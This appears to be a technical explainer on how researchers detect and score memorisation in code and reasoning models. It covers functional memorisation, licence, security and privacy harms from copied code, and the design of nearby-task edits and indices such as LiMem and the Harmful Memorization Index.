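Similarity also misses memorised text that the model is unlikely to write. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in its training data. They counted a passage as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any passage in a recent book by the same author, excluding that book's quotations from older sources. Such passages covered 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Passages that the model would almost certainly reproduce word for word within 100,000 attempts covered only 12.3%, so a search of its output for copied text would miss most of what it had memorised.

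A model can also reproduce memorised logic in rewritten code. Meeus and colleagues call this *functional memorisation*. They test for it as they did for copied text, by comparing a model trained on the function with one that wasn't. Ideally, the two models' training data differs only in that function. The function is *counterfactually memorised* if only the exposed model reproduces it.

The unexposed model is a control that shows whether the function is the natural continuation of the preceding code. Wikipedia articles written after a model's training can also serve as controls, but there the text changes and the model stays the same. A counterfactual pair keeps the text the same, so nobody has to find another equally predictable function.

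For functional memorisation, Meeus and colleagues replace exact reproduction with three conditions. Writing x for the original function, x_T for the output of the exposed model and x_R for that of the unexposed one, they require

$$\text{SIM}_{\text{text}}(x, x_T) < 0.75, \quad \text{SIM}_{\text{func}}(x, x_T) \ge 0.75, \quad \text{SIM}_{\text{func}}(x, x_R) < 0.75.$$

The exposed model must reproduce the logic without closely copying the text, and the unexposed model must fail to reproduce the logic. Text similarity here is measured with BLEU, which is based on shared runs of one to four tokens.

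Retraining a large model once for every function would cost far too much, so in the first version of the paper, from June 2026, the researchers used two saved stages of Olmo-3-32B. The unexposed model had finished its initial training. The exposed model had then gone through *midtraining*, a further stage with 100 billion tokens of data that included the target code. From a sample of 100,000 Python functions, a language model selected those with logic that an owner would want to keep confidential and rejected textbook algorithms and coding exercises, which left 7,422 functions of 10 to 50 lines. The researchers gave both models the first line of each function and up to 250 tokens of the preceding code, and let them write the rest.

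One of the functions calculates a salesperson's commission from a city and a sales volume. In Sofia, the rate is 5% on sales up to 500, 7% up to 1,000, 8% up to 10,000 and 12% above that. Varna and Plovdiv have their own rates. The exposed model reproduced the cities, thresholds and rates but arranged the code differently. One version loops through a list of thresholds for each city, and the other checks them in a chain of `if` statements. The unexposed model made up rates for New York, Los Angeles, Chicago and Houston. The exposed model's BLEU score was only 0.26, so a text search would have missed the match. But when the researchers ran the two programs and compared their results, the similarity was 0.95.

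The table shows how many of the 7,422 functions the exposed model reproduced but the unexposed model did not. All rows after the first two exclude near-exact copies.

| What the exposed model reproduced | Functions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | 8 | 0.11% |
| Near-exact text (BLEU of 0.75 or more) | 43 | 0.58% |
| Similar syntax tree | 154 | 2.1% |
| Same logic, most conservative judge | 290 | 3.9% |
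| Same logic, two other judges | 311 and 1,040 | 4.2% and 14.0% |
| Same results when run | 21 | 0.28% |

The judges are one language model with three different sets of instructions. Even with the most conservative instructions, the judge found almost seven times as many cases as the near-exact text comparison. The results range from 0.28% to 14.0%, depending on what counts as the same logic. The 0.28% is a lower bound because most of the candidate pairs wouldn't run in isolation. They needed missing packages, for example, or data from elsewhere in the program. Comparing syntax trees produced false positives for short functions and for functions that consisted mostly of print statements.

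The unexposed model also wrote 85 near-exact copies, against 116 from the exposed model. Only the exposed model wrote 43 of those 116. Both models wrote the other 73, which leaves 12 that only the unexposed model wrote. Exposure can't explain those 12, so some of the 43 are probably due to chance as well, and the same must be true of some of the 290.

The pair also falls short of the strict definition, which removes only a single function from the training data. Midtraining added a huge amount of other material, which may have improved Olmo's programming in general, so Olmo could have become able to produce some of the 290 functions without having seen them. The commission example is hard to explain that way, because programming skill would not reveal the rate for large sales in Plovdiv. So functional memorisation does occur, but 3.9% is only a rough estimate of how often, and it applies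 to functions selected for their distinctive logic.

A recited answer can also be counted as a generic failure if the model rewrites it. The model might respond to a nearby task with the old logic, but in code that shares little text or structure with the original reference solution.

### When the copy itself does the harm

In these examples, a match matters only as a clue to what the model learned, but some copies do harm even when the code is correct. In *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) generated 20,000 outputs from CodeParrot, a Python model with public training data, and found more than 40,000 distinct snippets that matched that data exactly. They required exact matches because a looser search might have flagged ordinary idioms as memorised. In a sample of 381 snippets, 277 contained documentation such as licence notices, and 239 contained program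 logic.

Yang and colleagues give an example of each of three harms:

- **Licences.** CodeParrot reproduced a function from a project under the Apache License 2.0. A developer who used it without complying with the licence, perhaps without knowing that there was one, could be in breach of it.
- **Security.** Another output looked up a user in a database by pasting the supplied ID straight into the query. An attacker can type a piece of database code in place of an ID, and the database will run it.
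- **Private data.** A third output contained a public IP address with a username and password. Predictability might explain a match on boilerplate, but it can't plausibly explain this one.

Copying can be a legal problem for larger models as well. *Copyleft* licences allow people to reuse code but generally require them to release derived programs on the same terms. *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave ChatGPT the first line of existing methods and the comments describing them. Of the methods it wrote, 1.48% scored above 0.70 against existing copyleft code by average similarity, and 3.35% did by maximum similarity. Adding the surrounding code to the prompt made close matches more likely. These figures measure resemblance, and some of the matches may be conventional code that ChatGPT would have written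 anyway.

None of these cases has to count as failure under high similarity. If a model reproduces the Apache-licensed function, passes the tests, and adapts the function correctly to a nearby task, this counts as benign reuse under the behavioural definition, but "benign" refers only to whether the code is correct. The insecure query can also pass, because it returns the right user for any ordinary ID. Its flaw appears only if a test supplies something like `5 OR 1=1`, which can make the database return every user. A leaked password isn't the answer to a programming task, so there is no nearby task on which the model could fail.

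Searching for similar code is the natural tool for these harms, and it doesn't always require the training data. *CodeGenLink* (2025) describes a program that searches the web for code resembling a model's output, filters the results by text similarity and clone detection, and reports the licence of the likely source. A false alarm takes a developer only a few minutes to check, so it makes sense to set the threshold low.

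A false alarm is more serious in a lawsuit. Cooper and colleagues note that litigants now frequently cite research on memorisation, sometimes for claims that the evidence can't support. A close match may be reason enough for a developer to look up a licence, but it doesn't show that a model memorised a particular program.

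## How is a nearby task made, and how is it checked?

Comparing programs can't settle whether a model has recited one, so researchers also edit the task and see how the model's answer changes. A *meaning-preserving edit* changes the wording of a task, or the names in its code, but keeps the correct answer the same. A *meaning-changing edit* is a small change that makes a different answer correct. A test for harmful memorisation needs a meaning-changing edit, because the old solution has to be wrong for the nearby task.

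### Opposite signs of recall

When an edit preserves the task's meaning, a model that recites the old solution will still pass. Such an edit exposes recall only if the new wording stops the model from producing the memorised solution, which causes a sudden drop in performance. When an edit changes the meaning, the sign of recall is that the model repeats the old answer even though the correct answer has changed.

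The paraphrase test and the nearby-task test can therefore disagree without contradiction. Suppose two models have each memorised a solution. The first can produce it only from the exact wording in its training data, so it fails on a paraphrase. It may not recite the solution on the nearby task either, because that wording is also new. The second produces the solution for anything that looks like the old task, so it handles any paraphrase but recites the old solution on the nearby task.

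| | Meaning-preserving edit | Meaning-changing edit |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer** | Same as before | Different |
| **Sign of recall** | Sudden loss of performance | The old answer, unchanged |
| **Recall that it misses** | Recall that survives rewording | Recall that needs the original wording |
| **Other causes of failure** | Confusing wording, gaps in knowledge | A harder task, a slip in the new logic |

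The 2025 version of *Memorize or Generalize?* applies both kinds of edit to a task to find the area of a rectangle. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o scramble the task's spelling and capitals ("fnid teh area") and, separately, paraphrase it. The meaning-changing edit required the function to calculate the area from the perimeter and one side instead of from two sides.

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved the scrambled and paraphrased tasks with the same program as the reference solution, but it failed the perimeter task. Its program for that task subtracted twice the known side from the perimeter but did not halve the result. If the perimeter is 14 and the known side is 3, the other side is 4 and the area is 12, but the program gives a side of 8 and an area of 24.

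This failure looks more like an algebra mistake than memorisation, although the 2025 version presents it as memorisation. The old program only multiplies its two inputs, while the new one contains a formula that the old task didn't need. Failing a nearby task is therefore not enough to show recall, so the later definition also requires the failed program to resemble the old solution.

### Keeping the meaning the same

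In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) edit text without changing its meaning and measure how suddenly a model's performance falls. They expect the model to do badly after even small changes to text it has memorised, but to decline gradually on text it has learned to handle in general.

For tasks described in English, they have a language model named BART write five paraphrases, which they order from the closest to the most distant. For tasks that supply code, they rename more and more of the variables. The edits are meant to be small enough that a person would ignore them or fail to notice. The model under test answers each version three times. If P_j is its average performance at edit strength j, then

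$$\text{sensitivity} = \max_j\,(P_j - P_{j+1}).$$

Sensitivity is the largest drop in score from one edit strength to the next. Suppose one model scores 0.90, 0.88, 0.40 and 0.38 as the edits get stronger, and another scores 0.90, 0.73, 0.56 and 0.38. Both lose 0.52 in total, but the sensitivity is 0.48 for the first model and 0.18 for the second.

Djiré and colleagues accept that a high value could also occur because the model knows too little to handle the reworded task. A low value is also ambiguous. If a task appears very often in the training data, the model may have learned to recite the solution despite small changes in wording, and it would then appear to have learned the general skill.

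The edits themselves can also cause a false alarm. De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, test whether models can still fix a faulty Java function after edits that change its code but not its behaviour. Unnatural edits can confuse a model with code it would never be given in practice, so they use only types of edit that people had rated as natural in an earlier study. To rename a variable, they have GPT-4o-mini pick a synonym or acronym that suits the context.

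By this standard, Djiré and colleagues' use of random strings as variable names is a weakness. Replacing a name such as `total` with a random string removes information about what the variable is for. A model that understood the original program could do worse without that information, and the drop would look like memorisation.

### Rewriting the solution before the task

To make nearby tasks for the October 2026 version of their paper, Chen and colleagues used GPT-5, a later OpenAI model. It starts from the reference solution and works back to the task description:

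1. Change one core element of the solution's logic. Renaming a variable doesn't count.
2. Keep the function's signature, so that it takes the same kind of input as before.
3. Rewrite the task description to fit the new solution, changing as little of the wording as possible.
4. Produce unit tests for the new task.

This order keeps the two reference solutions similar. If GPT-5 wrote the description first, it would then have to solve the new task and might write a very different program.

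Task 99 of MBPP+ is to convert a whole number to binary. In the nearby task, the binary digits must be in reverse order.

```python
# Original task: 8 becomes '1000'
def decimal_to_binary(n):
    return bin(n).replace("0b", "")

# Nearby task: 8 becomes '0001'
def decimal_to_binary_rev(n):
    return bin(n)[2:][::-1]
```

Python's `bin(8)` returns `'0b1000'`. Both functions remove the `0b` at the start, and the new one then reverses the remaining digits. It has a different name, but it still takes a whole number and returns a string.

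Keeping the same kind of input lets researchers reuse the old tests. For MBPP+, Chen and colleagues run the new solution on the benchmark's own test inputs to get the expected outputs. In the 2025 version, some rewrites changed the input format and the old tests no longer worked, so the researchers dropped those tasks, leaving 283 of the 378. The October 2026 version covers all 378. For BigCodeBench, they write new tests following that benchmark's guidelines.

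Reused inputs were chosen to test the old task, so they may not separate the old answer from the new one. The number 5 is 101 in binary, which is the same in reverse, so a program that still does the old conversion passes a test on 5. Task 284 of MBPP+ has the same problem. The original task is to check whether every item in a list equals a given value, and the nearby task is to do this while ignoring case. One of the original tests checks a list of green, orange, black and white against "blue", and the answer is False whether or not case matters. A list of "Blue" and "blue" would tell the two programs apart.

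If the original task's solution passes all of the new task's tests, a model can recite it and pass, and the method does not detect the memorisation. A simple safeguard is to run the original reference solution on the new tests and discard the pair of tasks if it passes.

### What the edits change

Chen and colleagues sort their edits into eight types, plus a ninth for everything else.

| Type of edit | What changes | Example | MBPP+ (378 tasks) | BigCodeBench (1,140 tasks) |
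|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component swap | One function, class or method | Variance instead of standard deviation | 13.8% | 34.5% |
| Data transformation | The data, before the main step | Take logarithms first | 15.3% | 33.8% |
| Constraint change | A rule, limit or condition | Use every second item in a loop | 22.8% | 16.2% |
| Logic reversal | The direction of a decision or ranking | Minimum instead of maximum | 18.0% | 4.4% |
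| Workflow modification | The stages of the program | Add a compression step | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Constant swap | A fixed value | Uppercase instead of lowercase | 9.5% | 3.2% |
| Operator change | One arithmetic or logical operator | "Not equal" instead of "equal" | 9.5% | 1.6% |
| Operation order swap | The order of the same steps | Convert an image to grey before blurring it | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| Other | Anything else | | 5.3% | 0.2% |

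Component swaps and data transformations make up 68% of the edits on BigCodeBench but 29% on MBPP+. If a model does worse on one benchmark's nearby tasks than on the other's, the difference could come from the kind of edit as well as the difficulty of the original tasks.

The types overlap. Replacing `nlargest` with `nsmallest` in task 330, for example, both swaps one function for another and reverses a ranking.

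An edit to the code also doesn't guarantee a new answer. In the order-swap example, converting to grey takes a weighted average of each pixel's colours, and an ordinary blur takes a weighted average of neighbouring pixels. These two steps give the same picture in either order, apart from small rounding differences. If the tests allow for those differences, the old program would still be correct, and the edit would have preserved the meaning.

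### Checking the new tasks

GPT-5 also judges each pair of tasks. It assesses whether the new description matches the new solution and whether the two tasks are about equally difficult. On the pair about decagonal and dodecagonal numbers, for instance, it points out that both formulas come from the general formula for a polygon with k sides,

$$P_k(n) = \frac{(k-2)n^2 - (k-4)n}{2}.$$

Setting k to 10 or 12 gives the two formulas. GPT-5 rates the tasks as needing the same level of work. That is true for a programmer who starts from the general formula. For a model that has to recall each formula separately, the dodecagonal one may be harder if it is rarer in the training data.

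Chen and colleagues also run every new solution and require it to pass its own tests. On MBPP+, the expected outputs come from running that same solution, so even a wrong solution passes if it runs without crashing and gives the same output each time.

Task 99 shows how an error could get through. For the number −5, Python's `bin` produces `'-0b101'`. The original solution removes the `0b` and returns the sensible `'-101'`. The new solution removes the first two characters, here the minus sign and the zero, then reverses the rest and returns `'101b'`. If the test inputs include a negative number, this meaningless string becomes the expected output, and a model that handles negative numbers properly will fail. GPT-5's review includes a suggestion that the description could specify non-negative integers, but only as an optional clarification.

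Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct passed the original task 99 and failed the nearby one. It may have reproduced the old conversion, but a faulty test could also explain the result. If a faulty test rejects a correct program, the failure can count as harmful memorisation, because a correct program for the nearby task looks a lot like the old solution.

Four human reviewers applied the same criteria as GPT-5. Unless a majority accepted a pair, GPT-5 produced a new version and the reviewers assessed it again.

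| Human review | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| New task is easier | 5% | 10% |
| New task is similar in difficulty | 91% | 79% |
| New task is harder | 4% | 11% |
| Accepted at the first attempt | 97.6% | 94.9% |

The acceptance rates imply that about 9 pairs on MBPP+ and 58 on BigCodeBench went back for another attempt. The high rates are good evidence that most descriptions match their solutions, which running the code can't show.

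The case on difficulty is weaker. Chen and colleagues find no sign of a general shift towards harder tasks, since the easier and harder ones roughly balance. This matters for a benchmark's overall accuracy, where extra passes on easier tasks can make up for extra failures on harder ones. But harmful memorisation concerns only tasks that the model has already solved, so harder versions can cause failures that easier versions can't offset. On BigCodeBench, 11% is about 125 tasks.

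Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as similar. Task 16 of BigCodeBench is to back up the log files in a folder and delete the originals. In the nearby task, the program must also search every subfolder. GPT-5 judged the two comparable, but the nearby task gives the programmer more to get right.

Because GPT-5 both wrote and judged the tasks, the same error could lead it to write a faulty description and then approve it. The human reviewers reduce this risk, and a second model from another developer would have reduced it further. Chen and colleagues also test whether GPT-5's wording alone lowers performance, by having the model reword the original tasks without changing their meaning.

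The advantage of using GPT-5 is scale. One round of rewriting, scrambling and paraphrasing the 1,518 original tasks across both benchmarks cost about $450.

### Puzzles with a computed answer

Logic puzzles avoid the problem of an unreliable reference solution because a program can compute the new answer exactly. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses Knights and Knaves puzzles. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which from what each person says.

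They set three requirements for an edited puzzle:

- It should look similar to the original.
- It should need the same principle and be about as difficult.
- It should have exactly one solution, and that solution should differ from the old one.

Write B_i for "person i is a knight" and S_i for that person's statement. A knight's statement must be true and a knave's must be false, so a solution has to satisfy

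$$B_i \Leftrightarrow S_i \quad \text{for every person } i.$$

The program tries every combination of knights and knaves and keeps the puzzle only if exactly one combination works. There are 4 combinations for two people and 256 for eight.

In one example, Oliver says, "Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave." Jacob says that Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight. The edit changes "knave" to "knight" in Oliver's statement.

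| Oliver | Jacob | Original puzzle | Edited puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Knight | Impossible: Oliver's statement is false | **Solution** |
| Knight | Knave | **Solution** | Impossible: Oliver's statement is false |
| Knave | Knight | Impossible: Jacob's statement is false | Impossible: Jacob's statement is false |
| Knave | Knave | Impossible: Jacob's statement is true | Impossible: Jacob's statement is true |

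Xie and colleagues call this a *leaf* edit because it changes a single claim within a statement. A *statement* edit replaces everything that one person says. After each edit, the program checks that the new solution is unique and differs from the original, and it makes up to 2,000 attempts to find an edit that passes. It always finds a statement edit. It finds a leaf edit for 76% of the two-person training puzzles, which leave little room for change, 98.8% of those with five people, and all of those with seven or eight.

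Difficulty is harder to guarantee than the answer. The number of people and the limits on how complex a statement can be stay the same, but a statement edit can still replace a compound claim with a simple one, or the reverse, within those limits.

The researchers also make meaning-preserving edits, which change the wording but not the solution. They give the characters unusual names, reorder the statements, or replace knights and knaves with another pair such as angels and devils.

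Another edit, which swaps the roles so that knaves tell the truth and knights lie, is harder to classify. The underlying puzzle is the same, but the correct reply changes because the truth-teller is now the knave. A model could fail by reciting the old reply or by assuming that knights are honest, as they are in most stories. Xie and colleagues keep this edit for reference and concentrate on edits that don't conflict with the usual meanings of the words.

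### Edits that make the old method fail

A nearby task can also be made difficult on purpose. For *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), 12 PhD students with strong mathematical backgrounds edited problems from the hardest level of MATH, a benchmark drawn from American school competitions. They made two versions of each problem. A *simple* edit leaves the original method usable, usually by changing only the numbers. A *hard* edit is a small change that stops the original method from working. For both versions, the students changed as little text as possible and made sure that the answer was different.

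In one original problem, three of the ten people at a round table are chosen at random to give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three were sitting in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people, and 10 of them give three consecutive seats, so the answer is 1/12.

In the hard version, the three present in a specific order. The first presenter must have been sitting next to the second, and the second next to the third. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices. The second presenter can be any of the ten people, and the two neighbours can present in either order, so 20 choices succeed and the answer is 1/36. A model that ignores the order will still answer 1/12, so the old answer is easy to recognise.

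Other hard edits raise the degree of a polynomial, remove a symmetry that made the problem easy, or make a number so large that trying every case is no longer practical.

A second annotator checked each answer. To find possible errors, the researchers then reviewed every problem on which OpenAI's o1-mini had given a different answer from the annotators, and confirmed that the annotators were right. After removing edits that failed the checks, the researchers had 279 pairs.

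Huang and colleagues measured the edit distance between each new problem and its original to check that the edits were small. They also used each new problem as a search query and recorded where its original ranked among all 279. A search scores 1/r if the original is in position r, so first place scores 1 and second place scores 0.5. The average score was 0.995 for simple edits and 0.986 for hard ones, so even the hard versions are almost always closer in meaning to their own original than to any other problem in the set.

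The hard edits deliberately break Xie and colleagues' rule that an edited puzzle must keep the same principle and difficulty. They can reveal when a model applies a familiar method without checking whether it still fits, which changing only the numbers would miss. But a model may also fail a hard version because it can't do the harder mathematics, so a lower score on these problems is weaker evidence of recall than an equal drop on problems as hard as the originals. To separate the two causes, Huang and colleagues have to check the wrong answers for signs of the old method.

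## How are similarity and failure combined into one score?

On each nearby task, researchers measure whether a model's program passes the tests and how closely it resembles the original reference solution. A benchmark has hundreds of tasks, so they combine these measurements into one score to compare models. They have tried several formulas, which can rank the same models differently.

### LiMem: accuracy and consistency

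Xie and colleagues designed a score called LiMem for their Knights and Knaves puzzles. The idea comes from a student who prepares for an exam without understanding the material, and so can solve the practice problems but not slightly different ones. The score should therefore be high when a model solves many puzzles as given but fails the edited versions.

The *consistency ratio* (CR) is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the edit. LiMem is

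$$\text{LiMem} = \text{Acc} \times (1 - \text{CR}) = \frac{\text{solved} - \text{consistently solved}}{\text{all puzzles}}.$$

Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 puzzles, and still solves 50 of those 80 after the edit. Its accuracy is 0.8 and its consistency ratio is 0.625, so LiMem is 0.8 × (1 − 0.625) = 0.30, the fraction of all the puzzles that the model solves only in their original form.

The score includes accuracy as a factor because a model that guesses is also inconsistent. A three-person puzzle has eight possible answers, so a model that picks one at random solves 12.5% of the puzzles. It then solves only 12.5% of those after the edit, which makes 1 − CR equal to 0.875. Alone, 0.875 would look like heavy memorisation, but multiplying by accuracy reduces it to 0.11. For eight-person puzzles, which have 256 possible answers, the score for guessing is 0.004.

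LiMem can never exceed the model's accuracy, so a low value may mean either that the model reasons well and solves the edited puzzles too, or that it solves very few puzzles at all. Xie and colleagues therefore treat a low LiMem as a sign of reasoning only if accuracy is high.

The score also depends on how many edited versions of each puzzle the model must solve. If a model has an independent 90% chance of solving each one, it solves 81% of puzzles consistently with two edited versions and 73% with three. Two LiMem values are comparable only if they come from the same set of edits.

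LiMem gives the same score to a model that repeats the old solution and a model that makes a new mistake. The edited puzzle always has a different solution, so it would be easy to check whether each wrong answer matches the old one, but matches would be weak evidence of recall in small puzzles. With two people, there are only three wrong answers and one of them is the old solution, so a random wrong answer matches it a third of the time. With eight people, the chance is 1 in 255, so frequent matches would be strong evidence of recall.

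### The March 2025 score: adding the two signals

Two programs can be partly similar, so a score for code needs to account for partial similarity. Zhang and colleagues used a different score in each of the three versions of their paper.

The March 2025 version adds an accuracy part to a similarity part. The accuracy part averages the model's losses on three altered sets of tasks: the nearby tasks, the tasks with scrambled spelling, and the paraphrased tasks. The similarity part is the amount by which the model's programs for the nearby tasks are closer to the old reference solutions than to the new ones, measured by AST similarity (the overlap between the programs' parsed structures). If they are closer to the new ones, this part is zero. The published values fit the formula

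$$\text{Mem} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j}\left(\text{Acc}_{\text{original}} - \text{Acc}_{j}\right) + \max\left(0,\ \text{sim}_{\text{old}} - \text{sim}_{\text{new}}\right),$$

where j runs over the three altered sets.

In one published result, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was tested after 40 passes through a set of training tasks. Its accuracy was 0.624 on the original tasks, 0.265 on the nearby ones, 0.509 on the scrambled ones and 0.602 on the paraphrases. The three losses in accuracy from the original tasks are 0.359, 0.115 and 0.022, which average 0.165. Its programs for the nearby tasks had a similarity of 0.639 to the old solutions and 0.244 to the new ones, a difference of 0.395. Adding this difference to the average loss gives a score of 0.560.

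Adding the two parts is a problem because either can raise the score without the other. Before any extra training, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 0.100, although its programs for the nearby tasks were closer to the new solutions (0.230) than to the old ones (0.157). The similarity part was therefore zero, and the whole score came from lost accuracy. Nearly half of that loss came from the scrambled tasks, where accuracy fell by 0.142, compared with 0.173 on the nearby tasks. The formula counts a model's difficulty reading text like "fnid teh area" as memorisation, even though the model isn't reciting anything.

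The next version of the paper introduced the Memorization Risk Index, which combines similarity to the original reference solution with the drop in accuracy on the nearby tasks. The October 2026 version uses the same two signals in its Harmful Memorization Index (HMI). Values from March 2025 aren't comparable with HMI values because both the formula and the nearby tasks changed.

### The Harmful Memorization Index: multiplying them

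HMI starts with the similarity between the model's program for a nearby task and the reference solution of the original task. For task i, this is the average of two measures:

$$S_i = \frac{\text{AST}_i + \text{Edit}_i}{2}.$$

AST_i is the AST similarity. Edit_i is 1 minus the ratio of the edit distance between the two programs to the length of the longer one, both counted in tokens. Each runs from 0 to 1. Sim is the mean of S_i over all the nearby tasks, including those the model passes.

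The other ingredient is the *relative accuracy drop*, the fraction of its original accuracy that the model loses on the nearby tasks:

$$\text{RAD} = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{nearby}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{original}}}\right).$$

A model that goes from 60% to 45% has lost a quarter of its accuracy, so its RAD is 0.25. If accuracy rises, RAD is zero. The index is the product:

$$\text{HMI} = \text{Sim} \times \text{RAD}.$$

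For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on BigCodeBench, Sim is 0.2132 and RAD is 0.4444, which gives 0.2132 × 0.4444 = 0.0947.

Zhang and colleagues multiply similarity by failure so that the index is high only when both are high. The table compares the product with a simple average for three invented models.

| Invented model | Sim | RAD | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuses the old code and adapts it correctly | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
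| Fails with unrelated code | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Fails with the old code | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.72 |

Averaging similarity and failure gives the same score to the model that adapts correctly and the model that fails with unrelated code, and that score is more than half that of the model that recites. Multiplying them gives the first model zero and the second a very low score.

Still, different combinations of similarity and accuracy loss can produce the same score. Llama's HMI of 0.0947 comes from a low Sim of 0.2132 and a large loss of accuracy. A model with a Sim of 0.9 that lost only 10.5% of its accuracy would have almost the same HMI. Zhang and colleagues therefore interpret the index alongside Sim, RAD and the original accuracy. HMI also can't exceed Sim, so its maximum differs between models. Even if Llama had failed every nearby task, its HMI could not have exceeded 0.2132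 unless its programs had also become more similar to the old solutions.

The choice between adding and multiplying also applies to the average inside S_i, because a program can be close in structure but not in text. *A Calibrated Memorization Index (MI) for Detecting Training Data Leakage* (2026), which covers models that generate medical scans, combines its similarity scores with a geometric mean. This is based on multiplication, so an image counts as highly similar only if it is close on every measure. If a program has an AST similarity of 0.9 and an edit similarity of 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5 and the geometric mean is 0.3. The ordinary average seems better for code, because renaming the variables in a recited program lowers its edit similarity without changing its structure, and a geometric mean would lower the combined score more.

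### Models that solve too few tasks

LiMem multiplies by accuracy, so it stays low for a model that solves almost nothing. RAD divides by accuracy, so it can be high even for such a model. A model that solves 20 of BigCodeBench's 1,140 tasks and then 10 of the nearby ones has a RAD of 0.5, the same as a model that goes from 600 to 300, even though a difference of ten passes could easily be luck.

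Zhang and colleagues deal with this by setting a *competence threshold*. They report RAD and HMI only if the model solves at least 10% of the original tasks and at least 50 of them. On MBPP+, 50 tasks is 13.2% of the benchmark, so the 50-task minimum is the stricter condition. On BigCodeBench, 50 tasks is 4.4%, so the 10% rule is stricter and requires 114 solved tasks.

They justify the minimum of 50 with the margin of error on accuracy. For a model that solves 13.2% of MBPP+, the 95% margin is between 3 and 4 percentage points. That is smaller than the 5 to 20 point drops they typically observe, but it is about a quarter of the model's accuracy, and RAD is measured relative to that accuracy. A model just above the threshold can therefore have a very uncertain RAD.

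Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct falls just below the threshold on BigCodeBench. It solved 108 of the original tasks (9.47%) and 3.25% of the nearby ones. Its RAD would have been 0.66, but the comparison of models lists it as "N/A". An appendix still gives the model an HMI of 0.1740, which the threshold is supposed to exclude.

The same appendix reports RAD separately for each type of edit, leaving out types with fewer than 50 tasks. This minimum applies to all tasks of that type, not just those the model solved. BigCodeBench has exactly 50 tasks with a logic reversal. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct solved four of the originals and one of the nearby versions, for a RAD of 75%. Solving one more nearby version would have lowered it to 50%.

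### Which tasks failed?

HMI multiplies one average by another, so it doesn't show whether the similar programs were the ones that failed. Suppose a model solves all ten tasks in a benchmark. On the ten nearby tasks, five of its programs have a similarity of 0.8 to the old solution and five have a similarity of 0.1. Five of the ten programs fail.

Sim is 0.45 and RAD is 0.5, so HMI is 0.225 whichever five programs fail. If the five similar programs fail, the model has probably stuck to its old solutions. If the five dissimilar ones fail, the model reused old code only where it worked, and its failures did not come from the old solutions.

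Zhang and colleagues also calculate an instance-level version, iHMI, which pairs similarity with failure task by task:

$$\text{iHMI} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k} S_k \cdot \text{Drop}_k.$$

N is the number of original tasks that the model solved, and the sum covers only those tasks. Drop_k is 1 if the model fails the nearby version of task k and 0 if it passes.

| Which five programs fail | HMI | iHMI |
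|---|---|---|
| The five with similarity 0.8 | 0.225 | 5 × 0.8 / 10 = 0.40 |
| The five with similarity 0.1 | 0.225 | 5 × 0.1 / 10 = 0.05 |

When a model has solved every original task, iHMI minus HMI equals the covariance between similarity and failure. This difference is positive if programs more similar to the old solution fail more often, and negative if they fail less often. Neither index shows this relationship by itself.

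iHMI is also closely related to LiMem. If every program had a similarity of 1, iHMI would be the share of solved tasks that the model then fails, which is 1 − CR. It is therefore Xie and colleagues' inconsistency measure weighted by similarity, but without their accuracy factor. A model that solves 10 of 100 tasks and recites the old answer on all 10 nearby versions has an iHMI of 1 and a LiMem of 0.10.

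RAD also hides individual failures because it compares totals, so a task that the model solves only in its nearby version offsets one that it solves only in the original. On MBPP+, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved 284 original tasks and 292 nearby ones, so its RAD and HMI are both zero. But it failed 86 nearby tasks, and the totals don't rule out that it solved the originals of all 86. It must have done so for at least one, because its HMI for logic reversals alone is 0.0073. An HMI of zero therefore doesn't mean that the model never recited an old solution.

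iHMI counts each of these failures, which makes it a better fit for the definition of harmful memorisation. But it also counts failures due to chance. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks and the same independent chance of solving each nearby version. On average it solves 50 of each, so RAD is about zero. Of the 50 originals that it solved, it fails about 25 of the nearby versions. If its programs have a similarity of 0.8 to the old solutions, iHMI is 0.4, although the edits made no difference to its ability.

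Selecting tasks that the model has passed causes this, because some of those passes were lucky. A comparison with harmlessly reworded tasks would show how large the effect is, since iHMI's rule also counts a failure whenever the model fails a reworded version of a task it had solved. Zhang and colleagues test models on reworded tasks, but they report RAD, in which gains and losses cancel out.

### How similar is "high"?

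The definition of harmful memorisation requires high similarity, but neither index sets a minimum. Every failure adds something to iHMI, however little the failed answer resembles the old solution. In the invented case, five failures unrelated to memorisation produced an iHMI of 0.05. A model that solved 20 tasks, then failed one nearby task by reproducing the old solution exactly and passed the other 19, would get the same score, although only the second model has shown harmful memorisation.

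Any two Python programs share some keywords and punctuation, and some BigCodeBench tasks also specify the opening lines. The `heapq` task requires solutions to start with two specific imports and the function's first line. The original reference solution then fills a list with random numbers, arranges it in the order `heapq` uses, and returns both the full list and its k largest numbers.

The program has 55 tokens, not counting line breaks and indentation, and the task description supplies the first 16. If the comparison includes those tokens, any program of up to 55 tokens that begins with them, as instructed, has an edit similarity of at least 16/55, or 0.29.

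This makes an average such as Llama's 0.2132 hard to interpret. It may reflect a few recited programs among many unrelated ones, or low similarity across all the programs.

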